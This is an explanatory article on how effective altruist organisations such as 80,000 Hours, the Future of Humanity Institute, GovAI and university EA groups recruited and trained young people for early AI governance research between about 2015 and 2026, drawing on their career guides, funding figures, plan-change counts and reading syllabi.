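# How effective altruist organisations recruited young graduates into early AI governance research

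## Effective altruism and the small field of AI governance before 2018

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement concerned with finding out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and acting on the answer. It took shape in Oxford between about 2009 and 2012. From about 2015, a few organisations in and around the movement began to advise, teach, pay and place young people who wanted to work on AI governance, the study and practice of how governments, companies and other institutions make decisions about AI. Many of those young people became the field's first researchers.

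### How AI came out near the top

Effective altruism grew out of comparisons between charities. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, names Toby Ord's study of health programmes in poor countries as a key early paper. Ord showed that the programmes' cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who did not prioritise could easily lose 99% of the achievable benefit. Effective altruists went on to compare whole problems in the same way, ranking them before choosing which one to devote a career to. They call this cause prioritisation.

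Global health did well in the early rankings, but longtermism changed them. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live in it. Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* calculates, in simplified form, that a hundred million years of habitable Earth would hold a million future generations at one per century. Those people cannot vote or buy things, so present institutions neglect them. On this view, the worst risks are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only the living count, but vastly worse if the people who would have come later count too.

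The ranking itself uses three criteria. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money the problem already has. Tractability, or "solvability", is the share of the problem that would go away if effort doubled. Written as ratios, the three multiply to give the quantity a career-chooser wants:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

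The careers charity 80,000 Hours rated problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. The scores were logarithmic, with two more points meaning ten times as much, so users could add them instead of multiplying. In the charity's 2017 profile of risks from AI, Robert Wiblin gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, based on an estimated 1 to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, because about $10 million a year was going to the problem, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, guessing that doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1%.

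A rough calculation shows why the total was so high. Cutting a 1 to 10% risk by one hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem. Divided among 100 extra people, the reduction is between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand each. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive, each extra person would save 7,500 to 75,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The result depends heavily on guesses about the size of the risk and the amount by which more work would lower it. If doubling the effort removed 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, the benefit would be a hundred times smaller.

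According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores made AI risk, its highest-rated area, over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, its lowest. Readers could change the assumptions by taking a quiz. Wiblin also listed the main objections: that machines beyond human ability are a long way off, that no single system will be able to do global damage, that AI will be easy to control, and that research now is premature. He answered that a significant and growing share of experts were worried, and that people don't need to be certain of a fire to buy insurance.

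### The size of the field around 2017

Early sources call AI governance "AI policy and strategy". Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, used the term in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which appeared on the 80,000 Hours site in June 2017. He defined the subject broadly, as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI", and divided it into short-term and long-term policy. Short-term policy dealt with problems society already faced: liability for driverless cars, small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy dealt with problems that would arise only, or much more sharply, once AI was far more advanced, such as accidents with systems at or above human level and instability between great powers.

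Many people already worked on short-term AI policy. Brundage pointed readers to Data & Society, Amnesty International, the Brookings Institution and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, among others. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy concerned the highly capable systems that might come later, and concluded that this area was much more neglected. Autonomous weapons fell into both categories, since he asked about near-term weapons and about their long-run effect on world peace. He conceded that the distinction was "not very solid", and that people working on an existing problem can be surer that it is real. Still, he treated short-term work mostly as a way to gain skills and credibility for long-term work.

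The AI governance field was a good size in 2017 if research on privacy, bias and weapons is counted, but the effective altruist estimates leave that research out. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and excluded near-term AI policy. His total was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, then $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016, with a very loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. Most of this paid for technical research. Total spending doubled in 2016, while budgets for AI strategy grew by about 20%.

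Farquhar found one large centre for AI strategy, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was much smaller, and a Yale team studying the global politics of AI was among the groups that relied mostly on low-paid or unpaid work. Good Ventures records two gifts to the Yale team totalling $299,320, enough for two full-time research assistants, travel, and part of the cost of bringing the team's leader, Allan Dafoe, to Oxford. Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list of places for long-term work, which 80,000 Hours later edited, has eight entries. Three are companies or laboratories building AI (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI), and two are American policy institutions with new AI projects (the Center for a New American Security and Harvard's Belfer Center).

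Nobody seems to have published a headcount for governance alone. Wiblin's figure of fewer than 100 people covered both technical and strategic work, so there must have been fewer governance researchers than that. In Sandberg's history, a photograph marking the 2017 launch of the Oxford governance programme shows nine people, including the institute's director. These figures all come from insiders, who had reasons to see their problem as neglected, and Farquhar warned that his industry numbers were very rough. But even if the figures were off by a factor of two or three, the field would still have been tiny.

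### The organisations

Five organisations did most of the recruiting or paid for it.

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, existential risk above all. It closed on 16 April 2024.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good, and takes its name from the rough number of hours in a working life. It began in 2011 as "High Impact Career", according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile opinion piece that is nonetheless useful for dates.
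- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which Techdirt dates to February 2012, took 80,000 Hours under its umbrella and worked to build the movement.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI policy and trains newcomers. GovAI gives its own founding as 2016, at Yale under Dafoe, and says it became an Oxford centre in 2018; Sandberg has Dafoe setting up the programme at FHI in 2017. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit.
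- Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project that their foundation Good Ventures began with the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2011, as Coefficient Giving's *Our History* recounts. It became independent in June 2017, by the account of GiveWell (2017), and on 18 November 2025 it took a new name, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.

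Some of the same people were involved in several of these organisations. Ord worked at FHI and helped to launch CEA. William MacAskill co-founded both CEA and, with Todd, 80,000 Hours. Brundage wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to AI policy while working at FHI. Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and it came to fund several stages of recruitment at once.

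### Why they looked for people, and for young people

In the movement's first years, money was short. Todd recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that the charity's early salary was about £15,000 a year. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he argued that talent had become scarcer than money. He defined a cause as short of a certain kind of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary.

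AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining good proposals. FHI and its Cambridge counterpart had won large grants but might not manage to fill the posts. Todd thought higher pay would not help much, since few people were interested and the skills took years to learn. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy might eventually have $8 billion to give away. In government, a donor can hardly buy better relations between the United States and China, or a better-run ministry, but a capable person can take a job there.

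Todd saw weaknesses in the argument. Anyone can fill a funding gap, but only a few people are suited to filling each talent gap, and it is harder to show by experiment that an extra worker has done any good. Some funders also held back because they doubted that AI safety research was tractable at all, which is a different problem from a lack of applicants.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported a survey of 38 people, most of them leaders or staff at 17 organisations. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.5 and shortage of funding at 1.2. They thought doubling their money would let them do 28% more good, and doubling the pool of applicants 49% more. When asked what the movement as a whole needed, they picked government and policy experts most often (23 times), but only six said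 their own organisation needed them.

These figures are rough. 80,000 Hours noted that many respondents probably answered by intuition, and that on one of the harder questions many gave the inverse of the figure they meant. Most respondents had attended the same leaders' forum. By 2018 the charity had also corrected its slogan, writing in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that problem areas lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general.

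Carrick Flynn had run FHI's recruitment for over a year when he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He thought the scarce skill was "disentanglement research", which meant taking a vast, ill-defined question, such as how an AI arms race might start and stop, and breaking it into pieces that other researchers could study. Few people could do this, and he knew of no way to identify them in advance except by whether they had done it before. The institutions were also too small to absorb newcomers. Flynn expected that most interested people, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for some time. He advised them to study, build careers in positions of influence, and stay close to the EA community until there was work for them. Paid fellowships were an obvious remedy for the shortages of both researchers and positions.

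Recruiters had several reasons to look to students and recent graduates. There was no established profession of long-term AI governance to hire from. If the skills took years to build, it made sense to reach people before they had chosen a graduate degree. Flynn suggested junior operations jobs to people "freshly out of school" who wanted a few years in the field first. FHI also had reason to prefer training its own researchers to converting specialists. According to Sandberg, plenty of people applied for its posts, but the institute often found them too narrow and too little interested in connecting their research with anyone else's.

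Todd remarked in 2015 that raising outside money seemed easier than hiring many people without "an effective altruist mindset", and that new people needed time before the community trusted them enough to fund them. This was a sensible concern for a small organisation, but it also meant that from early on some recruiters preferred people who already thought as they did, or who would come to.

### The beliefs at issue

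Shared priors are beliefs and values that the members of a group already hold before they study a question. Five matter here:

1. One can rank the world's problems by the good an extra person would do, and a career should follow the ranking.
2. The long-run future is a key moral priority, so preventing extinction outranks most other aims.
3. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, may come within decades.
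4. Such AI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe, at least of the order of 1%.
5. An extra person does more good working on advanced AI than on the harms of present systems, such as bias or surveillance.

A view counts as a prior only if the researcher held it before starting the work. Someone who arrives undecided and becomes convinced after two years of research has reached a conclusion, which may be right.

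The five beliefs also differ in how strongly they indicate where someone came from. Outsiders shared the belief about timing. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI quarterly update July 2017* (2017) summarised a survey of hundreds of AI researchers, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the organisation's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, as speculative at the time, but a good many computer scientists would have accepted it. Longtermism and the prioritising of advanced AI over present harms are stronger evidence of a person's route into the field.

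Even people inside the movement disagreed about priorities. The leaders surveyed in 2017 strongly favoured funds for the long-term future and for the movement itself, though most had initially prioritised global development or animal welfare. Among 1,450 people in the wider community, 41% still put poverty first. A commenter on *Survey of leaders in the EA community* saw this difference as a reason to be cautious about the leaders' ranking. It is also a reason not to assume that everyone who joined a student EA group held all five beliefs.

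### The stages

In February 2017, Farquhar suggested that the field might need a pipeline for strategy and policy work, perhaps a new Masters or PhD course. The EA organisations came to rely on a less formal route. In 2018 CEA described its outreach as a funnel, running from a broad audience through participants and contributors to a core and a leadership. In the passage Techdirt quotes, CEA valued bringing a few people all the way through more than moving everyone one step along.

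People entering AI governance usually began with career advice from 80,000 Hours, then joined a university EA group and took its reading courses, and then took a paid research fellowship at FHI or GovAI. Those who wanted to work in government went on to a policy fellowship in Washington. People could start at any stage, and a student might well take a reading course before reading a career guide.

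## How 80,000 Hours directed readers towards AI policy careers

80,000 Hours wanted to move people from a vague wish to do good to a job in one of its priority career paths. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) divided this process into two stages. In the introductory stage, readers learned the charity's basic principles online and perhaps made a small change, such as switching graduate programmes. In the "upgrading" stage, they read about particular careers, took one-to-one advice, got to know people in the effective altruism community, and entered a priority path. The charity first listed these paths explicitly in 2017, after work that included a survey of community leaders, and added AI safety policy and AI strategy.

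### From the website to an introduction

In its free problem profile on AI, 80,000 Hours argued that AI was among the world's most pressing problems and ended by offering help to anyone who wanted to work on it. About 3,000 people viewed the profile each month, and one or two of them were excellent candidates for personal advice. The more general online career guide introduced readers to effective altruism and covered the world's biggest problems, employable skills and the reasons for joining a community.

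The podcast took more commitment, since many episodes lasted two or three hours. Brundage was Wiblin's first guest, in June 2017. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Wiblin said that much of the latest thinking on AI strategy was not yet public. Brundage agreed that some of it was in internal Google Docs, and said the obvious next step after reading what was available was to contact people in the field. Newcomers therefore had to know researchers to follow the latest thinking. FHI hosted many visitors who wanted to learn about its work.

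Wiblin also asked whether beginners might do harm by speaking carelessly. Brundage advised them to talk to people and look at surveys of experts. Wiblin added that they could follow what Brundage and Bostrom were saying, and how they said it, to avoid sounding alarmist. This was reasonable advice about tone, but Brundage and Bostrom worked at the same institute, and a beginner who took the advice would probably have picked up their opinions as well.

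Applicants for 80,000 Hours' coaching, which the charity later called advising, wrote down their plans and questions in advance. Those it accepted had a 30- to 60-minute call. The adviser helped them narrow down their options, then offered introductions to specialists and pointed out vacancies and sources of funding. By 2020 the charity was spending three to four hours on each person.

In September 2017 the 80,000 Hours website had 162,640 visitors, about 3,000 of whom spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review. The charity received 225 applications for coaching and coached 41 people, roughly one for every 4,000 visitors. It expected eight of them to make a major career change within 18 months.

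80,000 Hours chose to advise the people it could help most and who had the best chance of entering a priority path. In its review of 2018, it described a typical strong applicant as someone who had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read its material on AI safety, and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme. Most of the people it coached already had some involvement in effective altruism, and 23% of the best applicants in 2017 came through the movement's EA Global conferences. Advising therefore did little to convert outsiders and mainly influenced people who were already sympathetic but did not know which job to aim for.

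Cullen, a Harvard law student already interested in effective altruism, applied to 80,000 Hours for advice in 2017. Cullen planned either to go into corporate law and donate the earnings, or to work on environmental or prison law. The adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to people already working on it. These introductions led to an internship, and GovAI then offered Cullen a job. By the end of 2018 Cullen was working there part time and intended to join OpenAI after graduating. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this path would have been quite unlikely without the charity's help.

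The job board let readers find openings without a conversation. When it launched in 2017, it listed about ten jobs, and the charity knew of nobody who had clearly changed jobs because of it. A year later it had 20,000 views a month and had led to placements at DeepMind, GovAI and Open Philanthropy. The charity also tried headhunting, suggesting candidates to employers. McIntyre spent three weeks on this in 2017, and two people got jobs.

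### Brundage's guide to AI policy

Readers who finished Brundage's guide could apply for the charity's coaching. He named four main roles readers could take in the field: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. A recruiter would talk people through their options, connect job seekers with employers, and convince people that AI policy mattered.

He ranked the roles by what the field needed at the time. There were few good proposals to promote, so he advised people with research experience to consider research first. He thought putting long-term policy into practice probably wouldn't become especially critical for years, and he wasn't sure where in government was the best place to do it.

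Brundage ranked short-term policy work lower. He thought it was "less likely to be highly impactful" because it had already received more attention, though it would be a useful or necessary step for many people. He based this on his own estimate that less than 10% of AI policy work was long-term, for which he gave no count.

Even if the estimate was right, readers could infer little from it about any particular job. A lawyer with a good chance of changing how courts use risk scores might do more good than the tenth researcher to write about arms races. That depends on the lawyer's chances and on how much more the long-term problem matters. Brundage wrote that the stakes were "much larger" in long-term policy, and referred readers to the charity's problem profile for the argument that AI was so important. Someone who doubted that argument would have had much less reason to accept his ranking.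 He did see some value in combining the two kinds of work, and suggested that people in short-term jobs could help connect the two groups.

Brundage also had fewer employers to suggest for long-term research than for short-term research. For short-term research, he could suggest think tanks, consultancies, technology companies, trade associations and any university with enough people working on related issues. For long-term research, he listed only the AI companies, the two American policy institutions, GovAI, two centres at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. GovAI comes first in the version now online, and from 2018 it was part of FHI, Brundage's own institute. He knew these employers well, but he also had an interest in their finding good recruits.

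Most of the practical advice was about getting to know people. Brundage told readers to attend conferences, ask about unadvertised jobs, and consider internships, because much of the analysis was unpublished. He added that local effective altruism groups could help them find "like-minded collaborators". Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded AI work at Open Philanthropy, answered questions in an appendix. He suggested that very self-directed people spend 50 to 500 hours on a problem to test their ability, and named Dafoe as the best bet for a PhD supervisor. Dafoe, Flynn, Todd and Wiblin were among the 17 people who commented on drafts.

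Brundage's long reading list also served as a test of interest, since he thought it "probably a bad sign" if all the material bored the reader. He called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "essential reading" for long-term policy, but also listed courses on fairness and accountability in machine learning. He told readers to form their own view of trends because experts disagreed so much. Readers could use the guide to enter either part of the field, though Brundage made it plain that he thought long-term policy mattered more.

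### From research to government

Flynn's post, later in 2017, was more discouraging about the near future. He thought most policy work would have to wait until researchers had a clearer strategy. Nobody yet knew whether a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents would make things better, and laws are hard to reverse. He therefore wanted most people to prepare, especially by getting influential jobs in the US federal government, so that they could act once the strategy was clearer. He also hoped that people in AI policy would form a community within effective altruism, with its own career network.

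Brundage and Flynn agreed that research came first, but Flynn was already directing most of his readers towards government or another profession, where they would spend years before knowing which policies to support. The clear advantage over waiting for a post at FHI was that governments have far more jobs. The risk was that people would enter government with a strong allegiance to the community but no settled idea of what to do there.

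80,000 Hours hired Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, to specialise in AI policy careers. In its 2018 review, it called policy careers one of the biggest gaps in the effective altruism community and said it hoped eventually to help build a network of over 100 people working on AI policy. Bowerman argued in his guide, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), that there was room for hundreds of people to build the expertise for such work in the United States.

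80,000 Hours summarised Bowerman's argument for the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He thought the US government was likely to be a key actor in the development of advanced AI. Competition might lead developers to neglect safety, and a government could worsen or prevent such a race. A good outcome was therefore more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and were concerned about its long-term effects. Bowerman thought the best candidates were Americans who had attended a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning, or could get into one. Some of the best long-term positions would be closed to foreigners.

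The guide drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, and three congressional staffers, along with outside advisers and AI researchers. Bowerman conceded that someone could follow this path for a whole career and achieve little, but he thought the work worthwhile because in some scenarios it would be extremely important. This is an expected-value argument like the one for AI risk, and it's hard to test because hundreds of uneventful careers would be consistent with it.

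New institutions also made policy work easier to enter. Helen Toner helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and 80,000 Hours directed listeners to Bowerman's guide in the notes to her podcast interview. Michael Page, a former lawyer, read the charity's article on talent gaps, moved to a management job at CEA, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and then became a research fellow at CSET. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work two years sooner.

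80,000 Hours wrote on its page *Our mistakes* that it may have been inefficient to invest so heavily in AI policy content before the pioneers of the career path had framed it clearly. Staff who wanted to write publicly about the subject kept running into controversies over how to present it.

Public interest in AI then grew quickly. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* describes how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew attention to regulation and may have created openings for policies against catastrophic risks. It describes the best strategy as still very uncertain, though parts of the field seemed to be converging on some ideas. *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025, gives much more specific advice. It offers five rules of thumb for choosing where to work and names promising places in each of five kinds of policy institution.

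### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours measured its success in "significant plan changes". It counted one when somebody reported switching career plans because of the charity and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its size and expected impact, and in 2017 they added ratings of 100 and 1,000. Successful moves into a priority path generally received ratings of 10 or more.

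80,000 Hours recorded 50 career plan changes rated 10 in 2017, up from 19 the year before. Five were in AI policy or strategy. Two of these people already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety after reading material such as Brundage's guide and speaking to the charity's staff. The other three were at top universities and had begun working with leading figures such as Dafoe. Two of the three had decided to do PhDs, one in law and the other in political science. Five people was a small number for a website with over 160,000 visitors a month, but a substantial addition in one year to a field of fewer than 100.

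To compare benefits with costs, staff estimated how much money donors would have had to give elsewhere to do the same good. They valued their ten best plan changes at $35.2 million, against total costs of $5.8 million, which included the value of what staff could have done in other jobs. One person accounted for $20 million of the benefit, with an 80% range of $700,000 to $60 million. Staff asked outsiders to check most of the estimates, but the charity warned that the results were useful only to people who broadly shared its views about problems and talent shortages.

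It was harder to tell what people would have done without 80,000 Hours. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, followed up in more detail with some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review, and some of them gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the charity had overstated its effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. Five changes that it had rated at 100 or more failed to meet its new standard. The charity concluded that it had been too credulous, especially about people with ties to the effective altruism community, who might well have changed careers with the community's help anyway. Cotra's check was serious but not independent, because Open Philanthropy had supplied half of the money in the charity's 2017 funding round.

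80,000 Hours replaced the old ratings with two systems. Staff investigated "top plan changes" in depth, while "criteria-based plan changes" covered more people and were quicker to rate. For 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 11 net new top plan changes and 188 net new criteria-based ones. It thought it had produced fewer plan changes in each of 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its leading explanation was that fast growth before 2017 had brought a new audience, including many people who were easy to help.

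The charity had other doubts about its influence. Its advice appealed most to people under 30, though it agreed with critics that a lack of senior people was often the bigger problem. It worried that fast growth might bring in people with worse judgement than those already there. It also admitted that it had neglected its effects on the culture of effective altruism and had not made clear enough that there were good jobs outside the movement's own organisations. Its full-time core team had grown from three white men in 2014 to seven in 2017, and it warned that a lack of diversity could easily reinforce itself.

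From about 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours gave readers the mistaken impression that it cared about almost no long-term problem except AI. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists and compared their answers with his colleagues' views. The community members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, two to five times as highly as it did. They also expected it to want about twice as much of the movement's labour to go to AI. The poll was tiny, but it suggests that some of the keenest readers took away a simpler and stronger message than staff intended. The charity responded by promoting other careers and publishing criticism of the focus on AI. By July 2022 it thought its recent content had probably understated how high a priority AI was.

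### Concentrating on AGI

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 disrupted the charity's leadership. 80,000 Hours (2023) regretted presenting the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model for one of its recommended careers. Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, after more than a year of interim leadership. The charity grew throughout this period, according to figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

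| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Hours of podcast listening | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |

Advising became more selective, going from about one call for every three applications in 2020 to one for every seven in 2024. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. It paused headhunting in 2021 and restarted it in 2023. Between then and mid-2025, staff ran 491 candidate searches for employers and learned of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference. These totals cover many kinds of work, so they don't show how many people went into AI governance.

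In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all of the tasks humans can do. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* argues that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the charity's staff had expected five years earlier, that few people were working to reduce the risks, and that there was still time to influence events before laws and norms became fixed. The charity would keep its existing articles on other problems online, but it would do little or no research into careers outside AI. It would still list other roles on its job board, with a higher bar for including them.

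Some effective altruists objected to 80,000 Hours' shift towards AI. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a young newcomer to the movement, accepted that the change might be justified but criticised the lack of transparency and consultation. 80,000 Hours had been a "cause-agnostic" introduction to effective altruism, where people could learn about many problems before choosing one. Others feared that newcomers who cared about global health or animal welfare would no longer find a way into the movement there.

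The charity replied that it was still impartial between causes. It had ranked AI first since 2016 and now thought that concentrating on it was the best way to help others, whoever they were. It conceded that this was a bet, that other problems would become more neglected, and that not everyone should work on AI. Readers with other interests could go to organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. Jess Binksmith, the charity's chief of staff, hoped that an explicit focus would make its views clearer to readers. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, responded to the charge that cause prioritisation was fading from the movement. She also wanted more research on priorities, and thought it was hard to stay open to changing course while focusing enough on one aim.

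The two sides meant different things by impartiality. An organisation can compare problems fairly and still conclude that one deserves nearly all its effort. But if it then stops investigating the others, it becomes less likely to notice that it was wrong. A forum user called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level. The charity said it would identify signs that the strategy was failing. In January 2026 it changed its announcement's reference to AGI arriving by 2030 to "within the next decade", because it had come to think 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date. It kept the strategy, which was reasonable because a delay of a few years hardly weakens the argument for it.

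The new focus may also change who enters the field. In 2017, a reader could start with the general career guide and arrive at AI by comparing problems. The charity now makes videos about AI for a mass audience, and the first long one had 5.1 million views by the time of its review. Its marketing staff have also tried to reach people whose first interest is AI. These recruits may well believe that AI is dangerous without having accepted longtermism or the idea of ranking all the world's problems.

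Readers may now move faster than they used to. In 2017, people took about two years on average to make a major plan change after first using the website. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded a podcast episode in which Todd discussed how to break into AI safety in three months.

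## How university groups introduced students to AI risk

Many students were involved in effective altruism before they spoke to 80,000 Hours, often through a university group that put on talks, discussions and reading courses. In 2020, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed the organisers of 222 local groups, 77 of them at universities. The median organiser spent ten hours a month organising. About half of the organisers were 25 or younger, so undergraduates probably often heard about AI risk from other students.

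### From the campus fair to the retreat

Organisers began by telling as many students as possible that the group existed. In Stockholm in autumn 2022, they used university fairs, then introductory lectures, then courses. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who took over Stanford's group in 2019, sent individual messages and emails and advertised on Facebook. He explained in 80,000 Hours' *Kuhan Jeyapragasan on effective altruism university groups* that he wanted to reach anyone who might be interested after hearing a one-sentence description. He thought universities were the best place to look, writing in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) that nowhere else had so many talented people with free time and the flexibility to choose a career.

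Interested students then applied for an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course of about eight weeks. Some were hard to get into. One online course, which organisers designed to help start new groups, had 80 applications for 16 places. Jeyapragasan at first put 15 to 20 fellows in one weekly discussion, then switched to small groups, ideally with three fellows to one organiser. Attendance rose, more people finished the reading, and organisers had time to answer each person's objections.

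Fellows could also meet an organiser one-to-one. Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship* offered these sessions to discuss fellows' plans and give them personal advice and introductions. Some organisers also held conversations just to get to know people, expecting that those who made a friend would stay and come across more of the movement's ideas.

Students who stayed could go on to a retreat, a conference, a specialist reading group or career advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) described one group member, "X", who went to more than 20 events in a year. X made friends at a retreat and became more involved, then went on to technical workshops and 80,000 Hours coaching. X now does technical research at a longtermist organisation.

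A student could come to prioritise AI safety within months. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee recalled hearing about Columbia's group as a first-year student from a friend who told him each week what he had learned in its fellowship. Banerjee took the fellowship himself that spring. Within three months of getting involved, he had flown to San Francisco for an EA Global conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one meetings, and then attended a retreat for longtermist organisers. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety, and soon became president of the Columbia group.

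Across all local groups, about 12,300 people came to at least one event in 2020, but organisers reported only 1,233 who had spent 30 hours or more on the groups' material.

### What students read

The Swarthmore syllabus from autumn 2021 lists the readings assigned to fellows at one of the movement's priority universities. Williams College's *Introductory Fellowship* followed a later version of the standard course.

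| Week | Swarthmore, 2021 | Williams, later version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scarce resources and the scale of suffering | The effectiveness mindset |
| 2 | Differences in impact between ways of helping | Differences in impact, with global poverty as the example |
| 3 | Animals and the "moral circle" | Concern for animals, and expected value |
| 4 | Longtermism | Existential risk, with pandemics as the example |
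| 5 | Existential risk, including AI | Longtermism and forecasting |
| 6 | Criticisms and internal debates | Transformative AI |
| 7 | Comparing causes | Criticisms, and forming one's own view |
| 8 | Planning a career | Putting the ideas into practice, mainly through a career |

AI took up very little of the required reading at Swarthmore. Fellows had about 70 minutes of required reading in week 5, mostly from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and 25 of those minutes were on pandemics. The only required piece specifically about AI was a ten-minute Vox article, "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". A long optional list included Ord's section on unaligned AI and a two-hour interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AI governance appeared mainly as one of four research areas in a short profile of the Future of Humanity Institute. In the later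 version, AI had its own week.

The order of the weekly topics mattered more than the time spent on them. Fellows first learned to compare ways of doing good by the number of individuals helped, and to multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. They then considered whether to extend their concern to animals and to people not yet born. By the week on extinction, they had encountered nearly all the premises of the case for working on AI. They mostly still had to judge how dangerous the technology was, a factual question that a newcomer could hardly settle by reading a ten-minute article.

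The course included serious criticism of effective altruism. Swarthmore fellows had to read "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", a review in which the philosopher Amia Srinivasan attacks the movement for ignoring how power works, and a piece on "Pascal's mugging", the worry that expected-value reasoning lets tiny probabilities of disaster dominate every decision. The optional reading included Carla Zoe Cremer's argument that effective altruists were becoming too alike in their thinking. A version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* used in Hungary stated that people in the movement disagreed about priorities and included a request that students not take the readings at face value.

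But fellows spent only one week on the criticism, after several weeks on the positive case and just before they chose a cause and planned a career. The Swarthmore guide also included advice to "take ideas seriously", which meant asking what they should do differently if an idea was true, and what they should do differently if it was false. A confident facilitator could easily spend more time on the first question.

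### How CEA chose and paid for groups

In 2020, CEA increased its focus on recruiting students from university groups. It gave extra help to groups at what it called "focus universities", including more calls with staff and early access to new programmes. It chose these universities mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings, the region's growing influence, the student group's record and the quality of the group's leaders.

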